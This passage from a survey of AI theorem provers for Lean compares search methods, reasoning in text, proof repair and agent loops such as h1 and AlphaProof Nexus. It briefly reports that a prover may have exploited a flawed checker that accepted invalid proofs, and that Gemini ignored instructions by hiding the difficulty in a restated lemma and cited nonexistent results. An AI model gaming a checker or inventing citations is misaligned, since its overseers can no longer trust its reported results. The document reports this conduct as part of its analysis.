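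BFS-Prover-V2 solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems with 7 billion parameters and 86.1% with 32 billion. Both scores are cumulative over repeated searches on the problems still unsolved, so they don't correspond to a fixed number of attempts.

Adding a planner let the larger model solve 22 more problems, raising its score to 95.1%. The planner is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model that Xin and colleagues did not train. It proposes a list of intermediate claims, and several copies of the prover all search for a proof of the first one. Once they find a proof, later proofs can use the claim as a hypothesis, and the copies move on to the next claim. If they get stuck, the planner revises the list, usually by splitting the difficult claim into smaller ones.

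The planner proposes intermediate claims, which is awkward for many step-provers to do. Liang and colleagues explain that Lean usually reports an error if a tactic introduces a new claim without a proof, so the prover can't easily set the main proof aside and work on the claim separately. (Wang and colleagues rewrote such tactics in Reaper-1's training data to fit their search.) BFS-Prover-V2's policy had therefore learned to prove a claim from a given starting point much better than to choose useful claims. The planner's revisions also gave the system more searches, and Xin and colleagues report no score for the prover alone with the same amount of extra search.

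As with earlier provers, some of the short proofs rely mostly on Lean's automation. One competition problem is to prove that f(84) = 997, where f is defined on the integers by f(n) = n − 3 for n ≥ 1000 and f(n) = f(f(n + 5)) otherwise. BFS-Prover-V2 proved it with one tactic, `simp`, using the two parts of the definition as hints. The proof by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes whole proofs, was more than 2,000 lines long.

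### Practice or pretraining?

BFS-Prover's policy has nine times as many parameters as OpenAI's 2022 model, and its base model had already trained on a large amount of mathematics. Either of these could have made the policy likely to choose the right tactics before expert iteration began. The simpler search would then be a result of better pretraining, and the policy would have had little left to learn from search.

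Results for Llemma, a model pretrained on mathematical text, suggest that pretraining is not a complete explanation. Wu and colleagues list its scores without expert iteration, from one search of up to 3,200 tactics. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 26.2% of the miniF2F test problems, and the 34-billion-parameter version solved 25.8%. OpenAI's much smaller model solved 29.6% after expert iteration, with a slightly larger search. However, later base models have been trained on far more mathematics than Llemma and may be much better at proving theorems before expert iteration begins.

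The two generations of BFS-Prover are further evidence that expert iteration matters. The first version's cumulative score was 73.0%, and more expert iteration at the same size raised it to 82.4%. Going from seven to 32 billion parameters added only 3.7 points. Reaper-1 provides clearer evidence, because its typical successful search became far shorter with the same base model. In these systems, search became easier largely because of expert iteration. Pretraining still matters because it affects which problems the first searches can solve.

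A policy's gains from expert iteration may depend on how familiar the problems are. Lai and colleagues tested their model on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, varying the number of tactics per goal. They gave each problem one search of up to 600 expansions.

| Tactics per goal | miniF2F test | ProofNet test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56.6% | 13.0% |
| 8 | 59.5% | 17.5% |
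| 16 | 59.0% | 19.4% |
| 32 | 57.1% | 20.8% |

On miniF2F, sampling more than eight tactics per goal didn't help, even though it increased the total number of tactics. On ProofNet it did help, and Lai and colleagues suggest that this is because most Lean training data resembles the problems in miniF2F. Similarly, BFS-Prover with two tactics per goal beat InternLM2.5-StepProver on miniF2F but scored only 12.4% on ProofNet, where InternLM2.5-StepProver scored 19.9% with 32 tactics per goal.

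### Training a policy to be searched

Expert iteration usually trains the policy to imitate successful proofs. This is a sensible goal for a policy that works alone, but a different policy may be better if a search will use its proposals. To see why, suppose that in the five-step proof, one policy gives the right tactic a probability of 0.9 at four of the goals and 0.01 at the fifth, while another gives it 0.5 at four goals and 0.1 at the fifth.

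| | 0.9 at four goals, 0.01 at one | 0.5 at four goals, 0.1 at one |
|---|---|---|
| Raw policy, one attempt | 0.66% | 0.63% |
| Search with eight samples per goal | 7.7% | 56% |

The first policy imitates slightly better, but the second performs far better with search, because eight tries are almost always enough when each has a 0.5 chance of success and seldom enough when the chance is 0.01.

*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) identified this mismatch for repeated independent attempts and extended its method to searches over proof trees. Ousherovitch and Tewari developed objectives for several kinds of search. Imitation maximizes the product of the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_L that the policy gives to the L tactics of a known proof. Their simplest alternative divides a budget of N tactics equally between the steps, so that each gets K = N/L tries, and maximizes

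(1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ) × (1 − (1 − p₂)ᴷ) × … × (1 − (1 − p_L)ᴷ)

This is the formula for the search in the five-step example, with K = 8. It changes how much each tactic counts in training. Ordinary imitation gives every tactic a weight of 1. Under this formula, a tactic with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.97, one at 0.2 gets 0.40, and one at 0.6 gets less than 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on steps that the search would otherwise miss.

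Ousherovitch and Tewari also derived objectives for particular search methods. In best-first search, the steps share one budget of tries, so an easy step leaves more for a hard one. When the policy makes separate attempts instead, the objective gives every tactic in a proof the same weight, which falls as the policy becomes more likely to write that whole proof.

To test these objectives, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model to imitate human proofs from Mathlib. Then they trained copies of it for one more pass over the same 76,003 proof steps, weighting the steps either equally or with the new weights. The 458 test theorems were not in the training data and had human proofs of two to five steps. The table gives the share proved with 256 tactics per theorem.

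| Search method | Imitation | Objective for that search | Equal division of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 21.2% | 26.6% | 25.1% |
| Best-first search | 23.8% | 25.1% | 26.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 20.3% | 22.5% | 25.1% |

Both new objectives also beat imitation in three versions of depth-first search. The equal division did best in all five searches that build a tree, although it uses no information about how these searches choose the next goal. But for best-first search, the differences from imitation were small enough to be due to chance.

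In another experiment, Ousherovitch and Tewari trained a separate policy for each search method and budget. The next table shows how many percentage points each policy gained over imitation.

| Tactics per theorem | Separate attempts | Best-first search |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | +2.0 | +4.4 |
| 64 | +4.4 | +4.6 |
| 256 | +4.2 | +6.9 |

All six gains are statistically significant, but the evidence that they grow with the budget is weak. The margins of error overlap, and at 256 tactics only about 408 theorems finished in the available time. At 1,024 tactics, only 56 or 57 finished, too few to draw a conclusion. The gain for best-first search at 256 tactics is much larger here than the 1.3 points in the comparison of search methods. That comparison used more initial imitation training and limited the running time.

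The new weights and BFS-Prover-V2's filter both reduce training on tactics that are already likely, but Ousherovitch and Tewari give unlikely tactics the most weight, whereas Xin and colleagues remove them. This may be because a surprising tactic in a human proof from Mathlib is probably there for a reason, while one in a proof found by random sampling may be an unnecessary step that happened to work.

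If the best policy for search differs from the best imitator, better training may not reduce the need for search. It can produce a policy that relies on search for repeated tries and specializes in making rare but important tactics likely enough to find. A higher score with search would then be weak evidence of how well the policy works alone. Conversely, imitation can keep raising the raw policy's success rate while concentrating it on proofs that search would have found anyway. Ousherovitch and Tewari's smallest budget was 16 tactics, so their results don't show whether the policies trained for search became worse at proving theorems in a single attempt.

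The right weights also depend on what happens after a mistake, which a finished proof doesn't show. If the search can always recover and has a large budget, missing the right tactic once hardly matters. But if the policy proposes the right tactic 20% of the time and each miss has a 10% chance of trapping the search permanently, Ousherovitch and Tewari's analysis gives that tactic a weight of 0.36, even with an unlimited budget. Learning how often such traps occur requires data from failed branches.

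## Provers that reason in text: from Lean-STaR to Goedel-Prover-V2

From 2024 onwards, several teams trained provers that can work without a tree search. Some write a sentence or two of ordinary language before each tactic. Others write a complete proof, often after thousands of tokens of reasoning, and Lean checks it only when it is finished. Some of their scores are for a single written proof, the closest thing so far to a measurement of the raw policy.

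### Writing a proof without seeing the goals

A whole-proof prover has to predict the goals that Lean would show a step-prover. In the induction proof of n + k ≤ m + k, it must predict that `induction k` will leave two goals, that the second will come with the hypothesis `k_ih`, and that dropping the "+ 1" from both sides will leave exactly what the hypothesis states. Without these predictions, it has no basis for ending the proof with `exact k_ih`. If it gets one goal wrong, the later tactics will probably fail, even if they look sensible.

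In *LeanTree*, Kripner, Šustr and Straka (2025) measured how much worse a model performs when the goals are hidden. They ran the seven-billion-parameter version of Llemma, which had not gone through expert iteration, on the miniF2F test problems. When it worked step by step, the model had ten attempts at each problem, with up to 25 tactics per attempt.

| How the model worked | Problems solved |
|---|---|
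| Whole proof at once | 9.6% |
| One tactic at a time, goals hidden | 5.3% |
| One tactic at a time, goals shown | 18.4% |

Showing Llemma the goals more than tripled the success rate of the step-by-step method. Without the goals, the model did worse working step by step than writing the whole proof at once. Best-first search with the same model had solved 26.2% in earlier work, but it could try about 13 times as many tactics. For this model, seeing the goals mattered at least as much as searching. A prover trained extensively to write whole proofs may predict the goals much better than Llemma did.

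### Lean-STaR: a thought before each tactic

The prover in *Lean-STaR* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sees the goals but doesn't use tree search. Mathlib's proofs don't contain examples of reasoning, so the team showed GPT-4 a goal with the tactic the human author had used, and asked for a short thought leading to that tactic. They instructed GPT-4 to reason forwards from the goal without mentioning the tactic. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model to read a goal and write a thought followed by a tactic. In expert iteration, the model attempted each training theorem 32 times, and the team trained it on the thoughts and tactics from its successful proofs.

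At test time, if Lean rejects a tactic, the model tries again at the same goal. It never goes back to an earlier goal, and each attempt is limited to 50 tactics, including rejected ones. The table gives the share of miniF2F test problems solved within 32 attempts, for two starting models of the same size.

| Training | Weaker starting model | Stronger starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Human proofs | 29.5% | 41.3% |
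| Human proofs, then expert iteration | 30.7% | 43.0% |
| Thoughts from GPT-4 | 32.8% | 43.4% |
| Thoughts from GPT-4, then one round of expert iteration | 34.0% | 45.5% |

The stronger model solved six more problems with thoughts and expert iteration than with expert iteration alone. Expert iteration added about as much without thoughts (1.2 and 1.7 points) as with them (1.2 and 2.1 points). Most of the advantage therefore existed before expert iteration began, and came from text that a much larger model had written.

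Best-first search did worse than separate attempts once the model wrote thoughts. Before that, with the weaker model, it had solved 30.7% of the problems, slightly more than separate attempts did. With thoughts and two rounds of expert iteration, it solved 26.2%, while separate attempts solved 34.8%. Lin, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the search ranking its options by average token probability. When most of the tokens belong to a thought, this average may be a poor measure of the tactic's quality. The result is a reason to drop this particular search, but a search guided by a critic trained on goals might have worked better.

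The thoughts helped little when the prover had only one attempt at each problem. The weaker model solved 20.9% of the problems in a single attempt after training on human proofs, and 21.7% after the full Lean-STaR training. With 64 attempts, the scores were 30.3% and 36.1%. Lin, Sun and colleagues think that thoughts make the attempts more varied, so the prover tries more distinct approaches when it has more attempts.

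These thoughts aren't search in text, because they don't raise an alternative and then drop it. They are also sometimes wrong even when the proof succeeds. In one example, the thought contains a calculation error, which doesn't matter because `nlinarith` does the actual calculation.

The more recent step-prover in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) combines written reasoning with search. The policy's input includes the current goal, a rough idea for the proof, and a detailed plan. The search changes the goal but not the plan, so its findings can't improve the plan. The prompt only includes a warning that the plan may be partly wrong.

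### DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5: separate proofs against tree search

*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared whole-proof writing with tree search using the same seven-billion-parameter model. The team built up its training data by expert iteration on complete proofs, and a larger model added comments explaining the mathematics. They also inserted Lean's goals as comments and trained the prover to predict them, which gave it direct practice at tracking goals without Lean's help, as it must when writing a whole proof.

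They followed this with reinforcement learning on about 4,500 theorems. The model writes 32 proofs of a theorem, and each gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. Training compares each proof's reward with the average for the group. If Lean accepts eight of the 32, the average is 0.25, so training makes those eight proofs more likely and the other 24 less likely. Expert iteration would have trained the model on only those eight. When all 32 proofs succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, so the team chose theorems that the model proved some of the time.

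Their tree search works with whole proofs too:

1. The model writes a complete proof, and Lean finds the first error.
2. The program cuts the proof off at the error and adds each working tactic before it to a tree.
3. It picks a point in the tree, adds the actual goals there as a comment, and has the model write the rest of the proof from that point.

The search uses no critic. It gets a reward whenever a continuation adds something new to the tree, which steers it towards parts that are still producing new goals. The table compares this search with sampling separate proofs on the miniF2F test problems. Each proof or continuation counts as one sample.

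| Samples per problem | Before RL, separate proofs | Before RL, tree search | After RL, separate proofs | After RL, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 53.3% | 53.5% | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| 25,600 | 55.8% | 56.3% | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| 102,400 | 57.4% | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.7% |

With 3,200 samples, tree search made no difference. With 102,400, it solved four more problems before reinforcement learning and six more after. As in the five-step example, search adds little once the policy guesses well. The results are consistent with a policy that writes most of the proofs it can find correctly from start to finish. But they come from one fairly simple search method, and a good critic might have made search more useful.

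Much of the search's benefit seems to come from showing the model the real goals. When Xin, Ren and colleagues left them out, the search solved 61.1% with 102,400 samples, two more problems than sampling separate proofs did. Removing the reward for new goals had the same effect. The search seems to need both, but the differences involve too few problems to conclude much more.

None of these scores measures the raw policy, since even the smallest budget allows 3,200 tries. With 32 separate proof attempts, the final model solved 50.0%. Increasing the number of attempts 3,200-fold added ten points, about four times the gain from tree search at the largest budget.

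### DeepSeek-Prover-V2: with and without written reasoning

DeepSeek's next prover learned from proofs that two models produced together. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) prompted DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, to reason about a theorem in ordinary language and write a Lean proof outline that stated intermediate claims without proving them. A seven-billion-parameter prover then tried to prove the claims one at a time, using the earlier ones as hypotheses. If it proved them all, a program assembled the complete proof.

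Ren and colleagues used the intermediate claims as practice problems for expert iteration, which trained a prover to write Lean code without reasoning first. They also collected a few hundred theorems that the small prover could not prove directly but could prove in pieces. They attached each finished proof to DeepSeek-V3's original reasoning and used the pairs to teach a 671-billion-parameter model to reason before writing a proof. Reinforcement learning then improved this reasoning mode, with a reward for each proof that Lean accepted. Finally, the team trained a seven-billion-parameter version, partly on the large model's output.

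The same model can therefore work with or without written reasoning, depending on the prompt. Each attempt here is one complete proof, with no tree search or correction, so the first row measures the policy alone on the miniF2F test problems.

| Attempts per problem | 7B, no reasoning | 7B, reasoning | 671B, no reasoning | 671B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% | 58.6% | 59.5% | 61.9% |
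| 32 | 68.0% | 75.6% | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 73.2% | 79.9% | 76.7% | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 75.0% | 82.0% | 78.3% | 88.9% |
| Average tokens per attempt | 443 | 4,489 | 762 | 6,752 |

The small model scored the 55.5% in the first row with one proof per problem, written without seeing any goals. BFS-Prover, also with seven billion parameters, needed a search of up to 1,200 tactics for the same score. With reasoning, one attempt by the small model solved about as many problems as 25,600 proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which started from the same base model. The comparison slightly favors the newer prover, because it was tested on a version of miniF2F with some faulty statements corrected. It had also learned from a model almost a hundred times its size.

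Written reasoning raised the share of problems solved by only two or three points in a single attempt, but by about ten points for the large model with 8,192 attempts. For that model, one attempt with reasoning uses about as many tokens as nine without, and nine plain attempts would probably solve well over the 61.9% of problems that one attempt with reasoning solved. Plain attempts are therefore better when tokens are limited, while reasoning is better when more are available. The large model solved 82.4% of the problems in 32 attempts with reasoning, more than it solved in 8,192 attempts without, which used about 29 times as many tokens. It seems very unlikely to find some proofs unless it plans them first.

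Part of this difference may come from training, because the reasoning mode was trained with reinforcement learning, while the plain mode relied mainly on expert iteration. The plain mode also involves some reasoning. Ren and colleagues noticed that the large model often put short comments resembling reasoning steps into its Lean code, though the prompt hadn't asked for any.

On PutnamBench, a collection of about 660 Putnam problems in Lean, the small model unexpectedly solved 23 without reasoning, while the large model solved 16 in that mode. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill the small model had discovered during reinforcement learning. However, Kripner and colleagues found that two of the published PutnamBench proofs are invalid because they contain `apply?`, a command for looking up useful lemmas that leaves the goal unproved if it stays in the finished code. The small model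 may have learned to exploit a checker that accepted such proofs, similar to how Evariste learned to prove 2 = 3.

### Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2

Kimina-Prover appeared at about the same time as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and also used reinforcement learning with long reasoning and no tree search. To get the first examples of reasoning, its developers took finished Lean proofs paired with proofs in ordinary language and had general reasoning models write the thinking that might have connected the two. Ren and colleagues explain that this is the opposite order from DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The first version, with 72 billion parameters, solved 52.9% of the miniF2F test problems in one attempt, 68.9% in 32 and 80.7% in 8,192. A later version reached 84.0% in 32 attempts.

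*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) added a way to correct mistakes. The team first trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, on proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They then trained the models on corrections, where the input includes a failed proof and Lean's error messages and the output is a repaired proof. In reinforcement learning, half of the tasks called for a new proof and half for a first repair of a failed one. The team also extracted the goals that failed proofs had left open and added these goals and their negations to the training statements.

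The next table gives scores on the miniF2F test problems. In the repair columns, each attempt consists of one proof and up to two repairs.

| Attempts per problem | 8B | 8B with repair | 32B | 32B with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 84.6% | 86.7% | 88.1% | 90.4% |
| 128 | 86.5% | 87.4% | 90.5% | 91.9% |
| 1,024 | 87.9% | 89.3% | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| 8,192 | 90.2% | not reported | 92.2% | not reported |

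How much repair helps depends on whether one counts proofs or text. Thirty-two attempts with repair can produce up to 96 proofs. Without repair, the larger model solved 89.8% of problems with 64 proofs and 90.5% with 128, so repair added almost nothing per proof. But repairs are short. The limit was 40,000 tokens for an attempt with repairs and 30,000 for one without, so the two-point gain took at most a third more text. Repair helped more on PutnamBench, where it raised the number of problems the larger model solved in 32 attempts from 43 to 57.

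Lin, Tang and colleagues also tested allowing up to five repairs per attempt and much longer text. The larger model then solved 92.7% with 32 attempts, which meant writing at most 192 proofs. Without repair, it had solved about 91% with that many proofs and 92.2% with 8,192, so repair clearly helped in a way that more attempts did not.

Lin, Tang and colleagues conclude from the model's high scores with few attempts that it "internalizes powerful reasoning strategies during training". It needs far fewer attempts than earlier provers, but a single attempt can now include thousands of tokens of reasoning, so the model does much of the work in text that it writes anew for each problem. Late in training, scores for single attempts rose while scores for 32 attempts fell, which the researchers countered by averaging the model's weights with those of its base model.

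Some systems combine provers of this kind with much more computing. Lin, Tang and colleagues say that *Seed-Prover* (2025) uses extensive search and refinement on each problem. They credit it with solving 331 PutnamBench problems, compared with 86 for their own model. Seed-Prover's successor, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), solved 581, with a budget of about ten days on an H20 chip for each problem.

### Expert iteration on repairs

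Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, applied expert iteration to proof repairs. They had observed that a few kinds of error account for most failures. On miniF2F, three error messages made up more than half of the errors from a version of Kimina-Prover, and the most common was that `linarith` had failed to find a contradiction. A prover that learns to fix one such error might then be able to do so in many proofs.

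For the first examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given a failed proof and a correct proof of the same theorem, both from the prover, and wrote the reasoning that leads from the failed proof to the correct one. In each later round, the prover attempted training problems and kept repairing its latest failure until it found a proof or ran out of budget. The successful sequences became new training data. Repeating this loop helps keep the examples current, because a prover's mistakes change as it improves.

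At test time, proofs are again found by tree search, but each node is now a complete failed proof. At every step, the program requests either a new proof or a repair of an earlier one. One version makes this choice at random, and the other uses a critic. The critic was trained to rank later proofs in a successful chain of repairs above earlier ones, and a fresh start above a failed proof that never led to a successful one. The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2, with each new proof or repair counted as one attempt.

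| Training and search | miniF2F test, 64 attempts | PutnamBench, 64 attempts | PutnamBench, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, new proofs only | 84.4% | 32 problems | 41 problems |
| More training on direct proofs, new proofs only | 84.8% | 28 problems | 44 problems |
| Repair training, random choice | 84.4% | 63 problems | 104 problems |
| Repair training, critic's choice | 86.9% | 63 problems | 110 problems |

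The model in the second row, a control, trained on nearly twice as many examples as the repair model, all direct proofs, and gained almost nothing. Most of the improvement on PutnamBench came from repair, and the critic added six problems at most. With random choice, only about six of the 256 attempts are new proofs on average, and the rest are repairs.

The starting point of 41 problems makes the gain look larger than it is, however, because Li, Tian and Wang switched off Goedel-Prover-V2's proof repair. With repair on, the original model had solved 86 problems in 184 attempts, or up to 552 written proofs. Solving 110 with 256 is still a clear improvement. Repair also has limits. On the hardest miniF2F problems, it fixed a failed `linarith` call less than once in a thousand tries. Such a failure often means that the claim does not follow from the available facts, which a local change can't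 fix.

The repair model's reasoning was also shorter. On PutnamBench, it wrote about 3,600 tokens per attempt, compared with about 10,100 for the original model, though it had to read far more. Li, Tian and Wang suggest that the failed proof preserves earlier progress, so the model needn't work everything out again. Some of the trial and error thus moved back out of the reasoning text and into a program that stores failed proofs and decides which to revise.

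### Where the reasoning came from

A prover that reasons in text may write that an approach won't work and then try another. The training recipes suggest that the model didn't learn this behavior by internalizing tree search, although the two look similar.

| Prover | Source of the first reasoning texts | What later training favored |
|---|---|---|
| Lean-STaR | GPT-4, given the correct tactic | Thoughts and tactics from successful proofs |
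| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | A larger model, commenting on finished proofs | Proofs that Lean accepted |
| Kimina-Prover | General reasoning models, given finished proofs | Success in reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek-V3, planning before there was a proof | Accepted proofs, at first with a penalty for departing from the plan |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Accepted proofs and repairs |
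| *Compile to Compress* | Claude, given a failed proof and a correct one | Successful repairs |

In four of these recipes, the model that wrote the first reasoning already had the answer, so any hesitation in the text is an imitation of problem-solving. DeepSeek-V3 had to plan without a proof, but the team kept only plans in which the small prover could prove every claim. None of the recipes turned tree-search records, with their dead ends and returns to earlier goals, into reasoning for the policy to imitate.

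Reinforcement learning could still make backtracking useful. The reward applies to everything the model wrote, including abandoned ideas. If texts that abandon a bad plan lead to accepted proofs more often, training will make such texts more likely. It will also preserve useless remarks that appear in successful texts, just as OpenAI's loop preserved useless tactics.

Two studies offer some evidence about whether the text guides the proof. Ren and colleagues found that early in reinforcement learning, the finished proofs often departed from the plans written just before them. Penalizing such departures improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems, so following the plan evidently helped. Lin, Tang and colleagues found that deleting the reasoning from earlier attempts before asking for a repair lowered scores slightly, while deleting Lean's error messages lowered them much more. Neither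 test isolates the effect of the abandoned ideas, since a model that used its text only to plan and calculate, without weighing alternatives, could give the same results.

Repair training is the clearest case of a policy that learns to respond to failure. A repair model's input includes the failed proof and Lean's error messages, whereas Evariste's policy had no record of earlier attempts. In *Compile to Compress*, the input includes only the latest failure, which keeps it short but doesn't show whether the same idea has failed before. Goedel-Prover-V2 can keep its earlier attempts and the reasoning behind them in its context, so it has the information needed to detect repetition.

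## General models in a simple loop with Lean

Goedel-Prover-V2 allows only a few repairs per attempt, whereas h1, a system built by Moalla and colleagues, lets a model keep repairing a proof for days. The system uses general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which people also use for writing and programming. Moalla and colleagues did not train these models further. They built only the program that gives the model tools and keeps it working.

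### How h1 works

The model starts with a Lean file that states the theorem, with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, where the proof should go.

1. The model edits part of the file. h1 compiles the result and returns any errors and open goals. The model can make many edits in a row, and can also search Mathlib, look up definitions and test fragments of code.
2. The model submits the file when it has a complete proof. If it runs out of turns first, h1 forces it to submit.
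3. A separate checker compares the proof with the original statement. If the proof passes, the attempt ends.
4. If the proof fails, a language model condenses the record of the work into a summary of what Lean has confirmed and what went wrong.
5. The prover continues from the current file with a fresh context, which includes the summary and the checker's feedback.

h1 has no critic and no queue of partial proofs, and it doesn't require the model to split the theorem into lemmas. The model decides what to try next and when to abandon an approach. Unlike Evariste's policy, it has a record of earlier failures to go on.

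The instructions do push the model to persist. They tell it never to give up on a problem for being hard or open, and they tell the summarizing model not to repeat any claim that a problem is impossible. The summary must also attribute unproved beliefs to the prover, so that a wrong guess isn't taken as fact in the next round. On six open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, one attempt with the full instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions. The full instructions also explain the tools and the rules for a valid proof, so persistence may account for only part of the difference.

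### Results and costs

The next table gives results from single attempts. FATE-X contains algebra problems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam or beyond. Formal Conjectures is a collection of research conjectures written in Lean. The test set contains 100 of them that mathematicians have already solved. Costs are based on the models' public prices.

| Problems | Model | Solved | Cost per problem |
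|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | GPT-5.5 | 670 of 672 | $9.17 |
| PutnamBench | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 of 672 | $1.08 (estimated) |
| FATE-X | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 of 100 | $38 |
| FATE-X | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81 of 100 | $113 |
| Formal Conjectures, solved | GPT-5.6 Sol | 78 of 100 | under $9 was enough for 66 |
| 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 | $8.07 |

The models may have seen solutions to many of the older problems during training. This concern doesn't apply to the Olympiad result, because GPT-5.6 Sol came out before the contest. It proved all six problems, which people had already translated into Lean, in a total of 160 minutes. In 2024, AlphaProof proved three of that year's six problems, with up to three days per problem.

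Moalla and colleagues also compared h1 with AlphaProof on the solved conjectures, where AlphaProof scored 50 out of 100. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model with public weights, matched that score in h1 with an estimated spending limit of less than $0.30 per problem, and reached 64 with a limit of $4.89. A configuration error had switched off the summaries in these runs, so the model might score higher with them on. These figures cover only running the trained model, and there is no comparable figure for the cost of AlphaProof's 50 proofs.

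h1 then attempted 236 statements that the collection listed as open, and GPT-5.6 Sol settled eight of them. One concerns the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest N such that any coloring of the numbers from 1 to N in two colors contains k evenly spaced numbers of one color. The model proved that W(k) grows faster than 2ᵏ. Two of the eight were provable only after the researchers had corrected the Lean statement. The system also exposed faulty statements by disproving them quickly, including a version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture that lacked a necessary condition.

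All these scores are pass@1, but none of them measures the raw policy. In a test with a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, h1 called the model an average of 275 times for each of the 51 harder problems it solved. The most extreme successful attempt, on a Putnam problem from 1992, took 1,123 rounds of summary.

### What the program contributes

With the same model, small differences in the program can change the score greatly. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) introduced AxProverBase, an earlier loop in which the model rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback. Moalla and colleagues ran both systems with Gemini 3 Flash on the same 100 Putnam problems, with a limit of $20 per problem. AxProverBase solved 18 and h1 solved 69. On one problem, AxProverBase used the full $20 on 287 builds, 175 of which failed because the model imported library files incorrectly. With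 h1, which loads the library in advance, the model solved the same problem in 20 small edits for 15 cents.

Running Opus 4.8, Anthropic's general coding agent Claude Code solved 63 FATE-X problems with its own tools and 73 with h1's instructions and Lean tools, while h1 solved 83. On one problem, Claude Code submitted an unchanged file 170 times, whereas the same model in h1 edited the proof after each of 17 rejections and then succeeded. The model could evidently use Lean's feedback to revise its approach, but it did so more reliably when h1's program made it continue.

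The program also manages the model's memory. On the 100 Putnam problems, Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 when h1 summarized after every turn, 72 when it summarized every ten turns, and 60 when it summarized every 200. Rereading a long context takes few resources, but the model seems to use long contexts less well. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598 PutnamBench problems with summaries and 554 without them. The summaries preserve both useful lemmas and failed ideas, so it isn't clear how much of that gain comes from remembering the failed ideas.

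Some of the search happens in the text the model writes before it edits the file. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of the 100 Putnam problems at its low reasoning setting, at an average cost of $20.63, and 99 at its high setting, at an average cost of $5.34. It also compiled the file far less often at the high setting, so more reasoning per turn replaced a good deal of trial and error in Lean.

### AlphaProof as a tool

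Another way to use a general model is to let it call a specialized prover. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested this with AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's system for research problems. Its basic agent is a loop much like h1, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model but without tools for searching Mathlib. (*OEIS Open* (2026) uses a similarly plain loop, with a limit of $50 per conjecture in its main test.)

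The full agent also lets Gemini send unproved lemmas to AlphaProof, which runs a short tree search of typically 400 simulations and returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. Ten copies of the prover share a store of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model ranks these by how promising they are, and a rule adapted from Monte Carlo tree search treats each whole unfinished proof as a node and picks the next one to work on.

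In the work on Erdős problem 125, Gemini had to break the proof into lemmas small enough for AlphaProof's tree search to prove. The problem concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums have positive lower density, meaning roughly that they make up at least some fixed share of the integers up to N for all large N. Gemini guessed that they don't and wrote an outline with several lemmas. AlphaProof proved all but the decisive one. Gemini then broke that lemma into smaller claims, one of which uses the fact that some powers of 3 lie very close to powers of 4. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved everything that remained.

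The full agent solved nine of 353 Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran simpler versions of the agent on the nine solved problems. The basic agent solved all nine, with 100 attempts at each. On the six problems they compared most closely, the full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent for two of the hardest, numbers 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much for the other four.

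Choosing problems that the full agent had already solved favors the full agent, which makes the basic agent's success more impressive. The basic agent's overall success rate is unknown because nobody ran it on the 344 problems that the full agent had failed to solve.

The language model's strength mattered a great deal. The basic agent solved none of the nine with either of two smaller Gemini models, and giving one of those models access to AlphaProof didn't help. AlphaProof alone also solved none.

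Even Gemini 3.1 Pro often directed its search badly. In many of the failed attempts that Tsoukalas and colleagues examined, it moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. It did this despite explicit instructions not to. It also relied on supposedly published results that did not exist. Lean prevents such attempts from counting as proofs, but they still use up the budget.

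### One long attempt or several short ones

Tsoukalas and colleagues gave their basic agent more chances by running separate attempts. Moalla and colleagues used the same model and Erdős problems to test whether continuing one attempt works better. The table covers five problems that all three systems solved at least once.

| System | Attempts | Success rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
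| h1 | 1 | 82.5% | $121 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic | 3 | 75.4% | $191 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, full | 1 | 76% | $317 |

These costs exclude searches that never found a proof. When Moalla and colleagues included failures, one h1 attempt reached the same 82.5% for $138, while three h1 attempts cost $202 to do at least as well. A search that keeps its progress had the same advantage in the five-step example.

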